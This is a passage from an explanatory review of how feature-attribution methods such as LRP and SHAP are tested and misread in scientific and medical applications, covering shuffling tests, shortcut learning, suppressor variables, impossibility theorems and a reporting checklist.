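Retraining on the real data with different random seeds shows how much an attribution depends on the starting weights. It doesn't show whether the attribution is due to chance, because all the networks train on the same cases and can fit the same accidental pattern. Ten networks might all attribute 70% to the gene because of such a pattern. Similarly, a linear regression gives identical weights each time it is fitted to the same data, but some of those weights may still reflect noise.

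A feature may be significant in one network and not in the next. Averaging the attributions over several seeds gives a steadier statistic, but each shuffled value must then be an average over the same number of networks. Choosing the best of ten networks for the real data but training only one for each shuffle also makes the comparison unfair.

*Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* combines both kinds of variation. It fits many small circuit models to the same neural responses and measures how well their connections agree. It then fits models to responses shuffled in a way that still lets the models perform the task. This controls for the possibility that models agree simply because they all have to solve the same task.

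*Validation and generalization of pixel-wise relevance in convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes a practical test of whether LRP maps from different networks agree. The test hides the pixels most relevant to one face-recognition network and measures the accuracy of a second network trained from different starting weights. If this lowers accuracy as much as hiding the pixels most relevant to the second network itself, the two networks probably rely on similar parts of the face.

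### Formal tests without shuffling

A formula for the null distribution would make retraining unnecessary. Horel and Giesecke (2020), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, derived one for networks with a single hidden layer. Their statistic is a weighted average of squared slopes, and for large samples its null distribution is a mixture of chi-square distributions.

Mandel and Barnett are sceptical of such formulas because many of the underlying theorems assume that training finds the best possible weights, which is hard to achieve or even check in practice. A formula must also allow for the randomness of training. They still consider a formula an excellent alternative for networks too large to retrain hundreds of times. Researchers could check such a formula by shuffling the targets in a smaller version of the problem and counting how often it gives p < 0.05, which should be about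 5% of the time.

### Shortcuts and confounders

All these tests compare the real data with data in which a link is missing, so any link that exists in the dataset can produce a significant result. If most of the horse photographs carry a copyright tag, shuffling the labels breaks the connection between tags and horses, and the tag's attribution will be far larger in the real network than in networks trained on shuffled labels. The p-value will rightly be tiny, because the tag didn't coincide with the horses by chance. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* warns that rejecting its own null hypothesis does not prove "universal causal validity, or semantic correctness".

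The same applies to confounders. Ice cream sales can help a network predict drownings because both rise in hot weather, and shuffling won't make that link look like chance. Shuffling whole groups can reveal that a network has only memorized the groups, but it doesn't help if all groups with the same label share an irrelevant marker.

Even the HLA allele's importance in González's study could come partly from how the database was compiled, since it combines results from 45 publications. If some laboratories studied only certain alleles and mostly published their successes, the allele would predict the recorded outcome partly by indicating the laboratory. It would still pass the shuffling test, and removing it would still reduce accuracy on held-out peptides from the same publications. Holding out whole publications would be a better test of this.

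## How domain experts use attributions

Scientists confirm that a network has predictive skill and then compare its attributions with what they know about the subject, because a small p-value can't show whether the network relies on a real mechanism or on an artefact such as a copyright tag. If the attributions agree with known mechanisms, the scientists conclude that the skill is neither luck nor an artefact.

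*Explainable AI uncovers how neural networks learn to regionalize* (Bennett and Nijssen, 2021) is a typical example. Bennett and Nijssen trained a network to predict the flow of heat between land and air at varied measuring sites, then used LRP to see what it had learned. The network behaved differently at dry sites, where lack of water limits evaporation, than at wetter ones. They took this as a sign that it had learned physically plausible relationships.

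Other researchers use attributions to explore rather than to check. In *Detecting climate signals using explainable AI with single-forcing large ensembles*, Labe and Barnes (2021) trained networks to predict the year from a map of simulated temperatures. Using LRP, they identified the North Atlantic, the Southern Ocean and Southeast Asia as the key regions.

*Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* (Mengaldo, 2025) combines both uses in one scheme. If the attributions agree with expert knowledge, the AI is considered trustworthy. If they don't, scientists should investigate, and may discover something new. But this means no attribution can be evidence against the network. A map that a meteorologist can't explain might reflect a discovery, but it might also come from a shortcut or a poor attribution method. Mengaldo partly addresses this problem by requiring that the network already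 predict well and that its attributions be accurate and reproducible, and warns that people often wrongly assume that attributions are accurate.

### When agreement is evidence

An attribution map that matches an expert's expectations is evidence that the network uses the expected mechanism only if a network that relied on something else would be less likely to produce such a map. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 50% chance that a network uses the expected mechanism, and a network that does would produce a matching map 90% of the time. If a network that relies on a shortcut would produce one 60% of the time, a matching map raises the probability from 50% to only 60%. If the shortcut network would produce one 10% of the time, the probability rises to 90%.

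The expert can estimate that second percentage with controls, for example by mixing the real maps with maps from untrained networks, or from networks trained on shuffled outcomes, and judging them all without knowing which is which. This shows how plausible a map can look when the network has learned nothing useful. These controls don't cover shortcuts, because a network learns those from the data. Testing for shortcuts requires a network deliberately trained to use one.

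It also helps to write down a specific expectation before looking at any maps. For example, "the forecast should rely on cyclones in the North Atlantic" rules out most of the globe, while almost any map would fit "the forecast should rely on active weather".

### Storms and atmospheric rivers

The main strength of *Explainable AI shows that a neural network learns extratropical cyclones as predictors* (Guillaume-Castel, Li and Sobolowski, 2026) is that it uses a criterion the network could fail. The network uses maps of wind and air pressure to predict whether western Norway will have heavy rain that day and on each of the next six days. Cyclones cause most heavy rain there, so the attributions should highlight cyclones. A separate tracking algorithm had already located every cyclone, so nobody had to judge the maps by eye.

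The skill score is higher when a forecast finds rare events without many false alarms. A perfect forecast scores 1 and a constant forecast scores 0.05. The network scored 0.60 for the same day and 0.11 for six days ahead.

They then computed LRP maps for all 840 days of heavy rain at all seven lead times. They counted a map as matched if its strongest patch of relevance was within 500 km of a cyclone's centre.

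| Days ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps matched to a cyclone | 93% | 86% | 72% | 54% | 37% | 30% | 34% |

Guillaume-Castel and colleagues expected the decline because many of the cyclones that cause the rain form only a few days before it. When they traced the same-day cyclones back in time, the number that already existed fell similarly.

Some matches would occur by chance. An average day has about 17 cyclones on the map, and circles with a 500 km radius around them cover roughly 6% of it. But a patch matches if any part of it touches a circle, so the chance of a match is higher than 6% and grows with the patch's size. If the cyclones were scattered at random, a round patch with a radius of 500 km would match about 21% of the time, and one with a radius of 1,000 km about 42%. The 93% is clearly more than chance, but the 30–37% for the longest lead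 times may not be.

The locations of the cyclones are stronger evidence. Nearly all the matched cyclones were over the North Atlantic or Europe, and almost none were over the Pacific. LRP tends to give large relevance to large inputs, so even an untrained network might highlight deep cyclones, but there is no reason to expect it to favour Atlantic ones. The relevance also had a sensible structure. For pressure it peaked at the centre of the cyclone, and for wind it peaked about 500 km out, mostly ahead and to the right, where the winds are often strongest.

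The study doesn't compare these maps with maps from untrained or shuffled networks. It also includes every day of heavy rain, whether or not the network predicted it, and 30 of its 46 years were training years. Separate results for correct and missed forecasts in the test years would show whether relying on a cyclone is related to forecasting correctly.

Radke, Fuchs and colleagues (2025) relied more on judgement in *Explaining neural networks for detection of tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers*. They trained networks to mark tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air) on global maps, using expert-drawn outlines as targets. According to the basic LRP rule, the networks detected cyclones from point-like peaks in moisture and circular winds, and atmospheric rivers from long moist bands and eastward winds. The researchers considered these patterns plausible.

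Their results for air pressure show how flexible that judgement can be. At first, pressure got only weak and noisy relevance for atmospheric rivers, which they found plausible because they knew of no rule-based method that uses pressure to detect these rivers. But they had standardized the inputs, which set average values to zero, and the basic rule always gives an input of zero no relevance.

To get around this, they added 10 to every standardized input and retrained the network. It detected storms about as well as before, and its average overlap with the experts' outlines was 37.8% instead of 38.1%. This time, pressure had relevance in long bands along the rivers, and they concluded that the network does use pressure, probably through the shape of the pressure field. If experts would accept a map whether or not it showed pressure as relevant, neither map is good evidence that the network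 works as they expect. The retrained network may also rely on pressure more than the original did. Pressure doesn't seem to be necessary, since a network without it as an input scored slightly higher.

They also used the relevance maps to make a prediction. Because relevance mostly stayed close to each storm, a network trained on global maps should also work on regional ones, except for storms cut off at the edge. In the test, the network found the storms that were completely inside the region but missed parts of the others. The overlap score fell by at most 5.6 percentage points for tropical cyclones and 14.4 for atmospheric rivers, which are larger and so more often cut off. This is better evidence than the maps looking plausible, because the prediction could have been wrong.

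O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, warn that a plausible attribution may not be faithful. They would prefer networks with components whose roles scientists understand, as in conventional climate models. As one example, they cite an experiment in which Beucler and colleagues compared three networks that imitate part of a climate model. The network without physical constraints made the best predictions in the present climate, but in a climate 4 °C warmer it did worse than the other two, which were designed or trained to conserve energy and water. Testing a network in new conditions can therefore reveal a weakness that isn't apparent in familiar ones.

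### Marker genes and gene regulation

Biologists have lists of marker genes, whose activity identifies a type of cell, so they can score attributions against these lists instead of inspecting them. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues did this in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) for large networks pretrained on the gene activity of single cells. They added a simple cell-type classifier to each network and used LRP to explain the predictions.

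The LRP rankings placed marker genes much higher than chance or a ranking by activity alone would. For 22 subtypes of blood cell, the rankings also agreed better with the marker lists when the network's prediction was correct than when it was wrong. This comparison, which the Norwegian study did not make, links the attributions to the network's success.

Some of the networks read the genes as a list, in order of activity, and relevance was concentrated at the top of the list. The genes at the top may be informative, or they may get relevance simply because they come early. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues note that we can't tell which explanation is right from this pattern alone.

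They also tested whether attributions can reveal which genes regulate which others. Nobody knows this completely for real cells, so they simulated cells with 128 genes and a known regulatory network. A neural network learned to predict how disturbing one gene affects the others. Its predictions captured the main responses, but their typical error over all genes was 0.855, worse than the 0.606 from always predicting the average disturbed cell.

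In practice, a biologist would know only a few of the regulatory links. To imitate this, the researchers took the six genes that responded most strongly to each disturbance and revealed only which of these the disturbed gene regulates directly. They then counted how many of the direct targets were among the 20 genes with the highest LRP scores, and compared the result with three controls.

| Control | Did the LRP scores do better? |
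|---|---|
| Random genes as the targets | Yes |
| Targets exchanged between disturbances | Yes |
| Rewired regulatory network, with the same number of links into and out of each gene | No |

The LRP scores had identified genes that respond strongly, but not the ones that respond directly. With only the first two controls, the study would have seemed to show that attributions recover regulatory links. Although all three controls were random, the conclusion depended on which one was used.

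Using the complete regulatory network as the reference gave better results. With this reference, LRP scores for the disturbed gene's activity identified direct links better than expected from the rewired networks (p = 0.001), but they didn't show whether a link raised or lowered the target's activity.

Attributions were more useful for diagnosing the model. One input tells the network which gene has been disturbed, and that input's share of the total relevance had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the quality of the prediction, or 0.67 after adjustment for simple properties of the output. Attributions could also be used to detect learning early. After 5 of the 20 rounds of training, the LRP scores agreed with the known links better than those of untrained networks, while the network's predictions did not.

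### Hospital markers on chest X-rays

Medicine has some of the clearest cases of attributions showing that a network was right for the wrong reason. In 2018, Zech and colleagues found that networks for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays could identify which hospital an image came from. Pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, so identifying the hospital helped predict pneumonia.

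*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) found a similar problem in networks for detecting COVID-19. The X-rays of patients with and without the disease came from different collections, so a network could use any difference between the collections to tell the two groups apart. Accuracy was very high on new images from the same collections but fell sharply on images from elsewhere. Besides the lungs, the attributions often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body.

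A doctor can recognise this fault at once, because a letter in the corner can't be a symptom. If the collections had differed in brightness or contrast instead, the maps would have been less helpful, because the relevance might have fallen on the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at another hospital isn't always enough, because the same shortcut may work there.

The same danger exists in other kinds of medical image. Delzer and Bender trained a network to detect breast cancer in tissue samples from two hospitals whose images have slightly different colours. In their training data, 98% of the images with cancer came from one hospital and 98% of those without came from the other. The network classified 99% of the validation images correctly, but these had the same imbalance. On a test set with equal numbers of each combination of hospital and diagnosis, its accuracy was 55%,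 little better than guessing.

### Finding and removing shortcuts

The copyright tag on the horse photographs comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019). The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag, and LRP suggested that an image classifier relied on it. The researchers confirmed this by editing the pictures. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a car, the classifier mistook the car for a horse.

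Looking at maps one by one is slow, so Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy's clusters of maps would reveal known shortcuts in five image collections. In the first four rows of this table, only 20 of the 1,000 training and validation images contradicted the shortcut. They also made a milder version of each of these four collections. The fifth has a natural shortcut and only one version.

| Task | Shortcut | Accuracy on validation images | Average accuracy over four groups | The same after CFKD | Usable groups from SpRAy |
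|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Background brightness | 97.5% | 51.1% | 94.5% | Both versions |
| Smiling | Strength of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 79.6% | One of two |
| Blond hair | Gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 79.1% | Neither |
| Cancer in tissue | Colour of the hospital's images | 99.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% | One of two |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 89.3% | 72.5% | 83.9% | Yes |

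The four groups are the combinations of class and shortcut, such as smiling people with a faint watermark. Unlike ordinary accuracy, the average of the four group accuracies gives rare combinations the same weight as common ones.

SpRAy worked reliably only for the squares. For the tissue samples it sometimes grouped images by a black bar that covered part of the picture, and for blond hair it grouped them by background colour. These may have been real shortcuts that nobody had planted, but Delzer and Bender had no labels to check this against.

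Even the successes took a lot of effort. Automatic clustering rarely gave usable groups, so the researchers examined many plots by hand, already knowing which shortcut they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge would have found the same groups. The appearance of the heatmaps was also a poor guide to the quality of the groups. Clear heatmaps of faces often led to poor groups, while less attractive heatmaps of the squares led to very good ones.

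The most successful method for removing shortcuts, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), doesn't use attributions. It came first in six of the nine tests. CFKD changes each image just enough to change the network's decision, and a teacher judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If a stronger watermark alone changes the network's prediction to "smiling", CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with the label "not smiling", so the network learns to ignore the watermark.

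CFKD made no difference on the milder version of the tissue data, where average accuracy stayed at 75.4%. The teacher in these tests was another network, trained on balanced data, so the results don't show how well a human teacher would do. Bender also helped develop CFKD, although the comparison includes cases where the method failed.

### What readers notice

Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and accept evidence that fits what one already believes, is a particular risk for people who read attributions. A heatmap shows which parts of an image contributed to the network's output, but not what the network detected there. A doctor who suspects pneumonia and sees a highlighted lung may assume that the network detected pneumonia.

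Readers can use attributions to detect a classifier's shortcut when the shortcut is easy to see. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no separate control group, and looking at the same pictures twice may have helped, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change.

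Clinicians did much worse in a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The 457 participants diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure that included chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions were systematically biased. One model, for example, tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the AI.

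| Help from AI | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Normal model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so a moderate benefit is possible. But even at the top of that range, clinicians with a biased model and heatmaps would have done worse than clinicians with no AI.

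Later studies suggest that explanations increase reliance on AI more dependably than they improve judgement. Prinster and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, gave 220 physicians AI advice on chest X-rays. Some saw the relevant area highlighted, while others saw a comparison with typical images of the disease. Highlighting led to more accurate diagnoses when the advice was correct, but it also made physicians quicker to accept the advice, whether right or wrong.

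Chanda and colleagues (2024) studied 116 clinicians diagnosing melanoma and found that explanations didn't improve accuracy more than the AI's advice alone, but did increase the clinicians' confidence and their trust in the system. This is useful if the system is usually right, but it could make a biased one harder to notice.

The students in the wolf experiment could see the snow in every explanation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to rely on artificial signals, such as a tag or a blurred background, and tested whether explanations would reveal these signals to someone who didn't already know about them. Attributions and two other types of explanation were ineffective, especially for the blur, which has no distinct object for a heatmap to highlight.

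Attributions also sometimes highlighted the artificial signal when the network didn't rely on it. An expert who sees relevance on a tag should therefore remove the tag and run the network again before concluding that the tag is a shortcut. A shortcut like blur may not show up on the map at all, so the expert has to suspect it first and then test the network on sharper and blurrier versions of the same images.

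## What attributions can and cannot show, and how to report them

Even when an expert has confirmed that a network relies on a feature, that feature may have no relationship with the outcome. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, begin with a very simple case. One feature contains a signal mixed with noise, and the other contains only the noise:

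x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

In this example, the outcome is the signal, x₁ is the signal plus noise, and x₂ is the noise alone. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly. If the signal is 2 and the noise is 3, the features are 5 and 3, and the output is 2. With a baseline of zeros, x₁ gets an attribution of 5 and x₂ gets −3, even though knowing only x₂ would not help anyone predict the outcome.

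Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a *suppressor variable*. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease related to blood pressure but equally common at every age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a network may need a patient's age to judge whether a reading is high. Age then gets an attribution even though it is unrelated to the disease.

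The −3 correctly describes the model, so a more accurate calculation would not remove it. Haufe and colleagues list LRP, LIME, integrated gradients, permutation importance and both versions of SHAP among the methods that give credit to suppressors. The conditional version of SHAP only reduces this credit. Suppose the signal and the noise are independent and follow the same normal distribution with a mean of 0. If only x₁ = 5 is known, the best guess is that half of it is signal, so the expected output is 2.5. Adding x₂ after x₁ lowers the expected output to 2, but adding x₂ first leaves it at 0. Averaged over both orders, x₂ gets −0.25 and x₁ gets 2.25.

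Faithfulness tests don't show that x₂ is a suppressor either, because setting it to zero changes the output from 2 to 5, and a model retrained without it would predict less accurately.

A direct check is to measure how each feature relates to the outcome on its own. The "pattern" method that Wilming and colleagues describe does something similar for linear models by replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the example, it gives x₂ exactly zero. But a feature that is unrelated to the outcome on its own can still be essential in combination with others. If the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two coins lands heads, neither coin predicts it alone, but the two together determine it. So the check can confirm that a feature is related to the outcome, but not that it is useless.

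Nobody knows how often suppressors distort attributions in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that SHAP, LRP and LIME all failed to reject them in simulations, but cautions that the effect may differ considerably between fields. This matters most in audits. For example, a nonzero attribution for sex in a hiring network can't by itself show whether the network is discriminating or using sex to remove an irrelevant difference between men and women from another feature.

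### Effects on the model and effects in the world

In the suppressor example, x₂ can rise by 1 in two ways. If someone edits only x₂ in the data, the output falls by 1. If the noise increases by 1, x₁ and x₂ both rise, and the output stays the same. The signal doesn't change in either case.

Sarpong and Commey list causal claims from published applied papers, including one that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution. That claim is false even as a description of the model. At A, the SHAP value of x₁ is 5 with a baseline of zeros, which compares x₁ = 3 with x₁ = 0, but raising x₁ from 3 to 4 raises the output by only 2.

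Claims about what would change the outcome need much more support than claims about the prediction. A network may correctly predict flu from a fever, and a drug that lowers the fever will lower the predicted probability of flu, but the patient will still have flu. Haufe and colleagues cite a proof by Karimi and colleagues that recommending changes to a person's features generally requires complete knowledge of how the data arise. Observational data alone can't provide that knowledge.

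Some versions of SHAP use causal knowledge about the features. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called DAG-SHAP. The user supplies a causal graph, with an arrow from each feature to the features it directly affects, and DAG-SHAP divides the credit among the arrows. A feature gets credit for its indirect effects through other features, but not for the part of its own value that another feature caused.

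A small example shows how much the attributions depend on the graph. Let the model be f = x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zeros.

| Assumption about the features | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither affects the other | 2 | 3 |
| x₂ = x₁ + a part of its own | 4 | 1 |
| x₁ = x₂ + a part of its own | −1 | 6 |

In the second row, 2 of the 3 units in x₂ came from x₁, so x₁ gets the credit for them. In the third row, x₂ influences x₁ instead. The network, the case and the total of 5 are the same in every row, and we often can't tell from data on the features which row is right.

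DAG-SHAP therefore needs a correct graph without loops and an estimate of how each feature responds to its causes. An unmeasured common cause can distort that estimate. Even with a correct graph, Sun and colleagues aim to explain the model's output for one case, not to estimate causal effects in a population, so an attribution to the fever would not show that it causes flu.

An experiment is the best basis for a causal claim. Raskutti and colleagues prove that when experimenters assign a feature's values at random, the feature is related to the outcome if and only if changing it affects the outcome.

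### What a zero shows

An attribution of zero seems to mean that the network doesn't use the feature. For most methods, only the reverse is true: an unused feature gets zero. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish several meanings of "irrelevant" and work out which of them a score of zero establishes. Applied to the measures in the earlier sections, their analysis gives this table:

| Measure | Does an unused feature always get zero? | What a zero shows |
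|---|---|---|
| Slope at one case | Yes | The output barely responds to tiny changes there |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | The slopes along the path are zero or cancel |
| SHAP, interventional | Yes | The contributions are zero or cancel |
| SHAP, conditional | No | The contributions are zero or cancel |
| SAGE, conditional, with the best possible predictions | No | The feature never improves the predictions, whatever else is known |
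| Ablation | Yes, if the network is the best possible | A new network could do as well without the feature |

The SHAP value of x₂ at A is an example of cancellation. Raskutti and colleagues note that researchers have not established how often this happens in real applications.

Slopes can mislead even when nothing cancels out, because they shrink as the predicted probability approaches 0 or 1. When Raskutti and colleagues explained a network's predictions for handwritten zeros, the slopes were close to 0 for the images the network classified most confidently.

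SAGE is different because it measures predictive skill. If the predictions are the best possible for every set of known features, extra information can't make them worse on average, so no contribution is negative and contributions can't cancel. A SAGE value of zero then means that the feature adds no predictive information, but the network may still use it. For example, a network that has memorized lottery numbers uses them, although they predict nothing.

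Taking the smallest contribution instead of the average, as MinShap does, can give no credit to features that are useful only in combination. Raskutti and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on the products of three pairs of features. Each feature was useless without its partner, so its smallest contribution was zero, and MinShap gave all six features an attribution of zero.

The claim that a feature is unused in one prediction is better supported by inspecting its separate contributions before averaging them. If they are all zero, the feature has no effect in any of the combinations tested. The clearest proof that the network as a whole doesn't use a feature is that its input has no connection to the hidden units.

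### Behaviour near the case

People also use attributions to predict how a network would respond if the case were slightly different, but these predictions can be wrong. In the example network, raising x₂ from 1 to 1.1 at A lowers the output from 7 to 6.9, and the SHAP values change from 5, 0 and 2 to 4.9, 0 and 2. The attribution of x₁ falls by the full 0.1 although x₁ itself has not changed, and the attribution of x₂ is still zero.

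*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is a general weakness of methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if its attributions for a sum of models are the sums of the models' separate attributions. The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the case does not determine its behaviour farther away, a condition neural networks easily meet. It also assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest. Under these assumptions, inferring the model's local behaviour from its attributions can be no better than random guessing.

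Two tiny networks with a single input show why:

f₁ = ReLU(x)

f₂ = 3 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1)

The networks f₁ and f₂ both output 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 2. With a baseline of zero, every complete method must therefore give x an attribution of 2 in both networks. But at x = 2, the slope is +1 for f₁ and −1 for f₂. Someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell the networks apart. If they say "raising x raises the output" with probability p, they are right about f₁ with probability p and about f₂ with probability 1 − p. Their average accuracy over the two networks is therefore 1/2, the same as a coin toss.

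The same problem occurs in larger networks because SHAP and integrated gradients are linear in the model. The difference f₂ − f₁ is zero at both the baseline and the case, so both methods give it zero attribution. Adding it to a network with many other inputs would reverse or reduce the network's response to x without changing any attribution.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to two practical tasks: finding which changes would alter a decision, and detecting features that a model shouldn't rely on. They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, a researcher can test whether raising x raises the output by running the network again with a higher x. For most networks this takes less computation than SHAP, and the answer is exact for the change tested.

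The theorem shows only that attributions can fail. Training doesn't select for networks with misleading attributions, and many networks are nearly linear between the baseline and the case. For A and the baseline (2, 2, 1), the SHAP values are 2, 1 and 1. Dividing them by the differences in the inputs, 1, −1 and 1, gives 2, −1 and 1, which are exactly the slopes. The inference is reasonable in cases like this, but showing that the network is nearly linear also requires running it on inputs between the baseline and the case.

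Later papers sometimes misstate the theorem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy both completeness and linearity, but SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both.

Their own theorem, which they checked with the proof software Lean, concerns rankings of correlated features. In the thermometer example, the networks 2x₁ + x₃ and 2x₂ + x₃ predict equally well, and retraining might produce either. A faithful ranking must put x₁ above x₂ for the first network and below it for the second, but a ranking that is stable under retraining must use the same order for both. Only a tie avoids the contradiction, so no method that always ranks one feature above the other can be both faithful and stable.

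In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68%. They recommend averaging the attributions over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when the difference between two features is unclear. This is good advice for describing what a dataset and training procedure tend to produce. It is less suitable for explaining to an applicant why a particular network rejected their loan, because the average may not describe that network.

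### What one number per feature hides

Joint effects, like the one between x₁ and x₂ at A, are also called interactions. An *interaction index* gives pairs of features their own numbers. The basic calculation compares the effect of two features together with their separate effects:

v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

For x₁ and x₂ at A, with x₃ absent, this is 5 − 6 − 1 + 0 = −2. With x₃ present it is 7 − 8 − 3 + 2, which is also −2. When the results differ, the Shapley interaction index takes a weighted average over the sets of other features. The other two pairs in the example have no interaction, so the full explanation is:

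| x₁ alone | x₂ alone | x₃ alone | x₁ and x₂ together | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 7 |

SHAP gives only the values 5, 0 and 2. The longer list shows that x₂ does affect the output and that its effect changes when x₁ is present. An unused feature would have zeros for its own effect and for every interaction.

Interaction indices still depend on the baseline. With the baseline (2, 2, 1), the network behaves linearly and the interaction is zero. The indices also produce long lists, since 20 features form 190 pairs and 1,000 features form almost half a million. Pairs aren't always enough, either. If a detector responds only when five patches of an image are all visible, the effect belongs to all five.

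Scoring whole groups keeps the list short. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features separately can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scoring groups can succeed. For example, if a detector outputs 1 only when two patches are both visible, hiding either patch or both lowers the output by 1. Additive scores that are correct for each patch alone would predict a drop of 2 when both are hidden. A single score of 1 for the group is correct, provided someone has chosen the right group.

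### Whether to use a simpler model

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that scientists should build interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. In a passage that O'Loughlin and colleagues quote, she objects that many explanation methods show how predictions relate to features without being faithful to the original model.

Haufe and colleagues answer that simple models can be misread in the same way. Even with a model as simple as x₁ − x₂, people may wrongly conclude from the weight of −1 that x₂ is related to the outcome. They add that generalized additive models, which give each feature its own curve, have the same problem, and that a model with only a few non-zero weights may still include a suppressor.

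This answer is right about the world, but it doesn't refute Rudin's argument, which is about the model. The formula x₁ − x₂ shows how the output responds to every change, and a weight of zero means that the model ignores a feature, so there is no need to choose between LRP, LIME and SHAP. It therefore makes sense to try a simple model first and use it if it predicts about as well as the network. In the gait study, for instance, some linear models identified nearly everyone.

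O'Loughlin and colleagues suggest trying to understand a network's components when a simple model isn't accurate enough. They distinguish knowing that a model performs well, knowing how its outputs relate to its inputs, and knowing which part of it causes a success or failure. Attributions provide only the second kind of knowledge. As an example of the third, they cite work by Bau and colleagues that identified groups of units controlling whether an image-generating network draws trees or doors.

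### A reporting checklist, filled in

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items for any study that uses additive attributions. The items cover the question, the method and the evidence in enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculation. Having someone else repeat it also guards against manipulated explanations, a risk that Haufe and colleagues note.

Here is the checklist for the SHAP values of the example network at A:

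| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | f = 2h₁ + h₂, with weights set by hand and no training data; the output of 7 at (3, 1, 2) |
| 2. Features and display | x₁, x₂ and x₃, ungrouped; signed values, not rescaled |
| 3. Baseline | (0, 0, 0), where the output is 0 |
| 4. Meaning of absence | An absent feature takes its baseline value |
| 5. Sampling of feature sets | None; the calculation uses all eight sets |
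| 6. Properties | Complete (5 + 0 + 2 = 7), consistent and symmetric |
| 7. Approximation error | None; every run gives the same result |
| 8. Sanity check | Exchanging the output weights, 2 and 1, changes the attributions to 2.5, 1.5 and 4 |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Removing each feature alone lowers the output by 4, −1 and 2; raising x₂ by 0.1 changes no attribution by more than 0.1 |
| 10. Known failure modes | The zero for x₂ hides effects of +1 and −1; inputs such as (3, 0, 2) could be off-manifold in real data |

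The ninth entry is a warning not to treat the attributions, 5 and 0, as the effects of removing the features, which are 4 and −1. Exchanging two weights is only a minimal sanity check, and a larger network would need many random replacements.

Sarpong and Commey's checklist is a proposal, and it lacks separate items for three things that studies drawing conclusions about the world should report: the network's predictive skill on unseen data, the attributions that arise by chance after shuffling, and how much attributions vary when the network is retrained. These studies should also report how each important feature relates to the outcome on its own.

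It also helps to write out the conclusion that the numbers support, such as "Compared with an input of zeros, x₁ contributes most to the network's output of 7. x₂ contributes zero on average because it raises the output when x₁ is absent and lowers it when x₁ is present."
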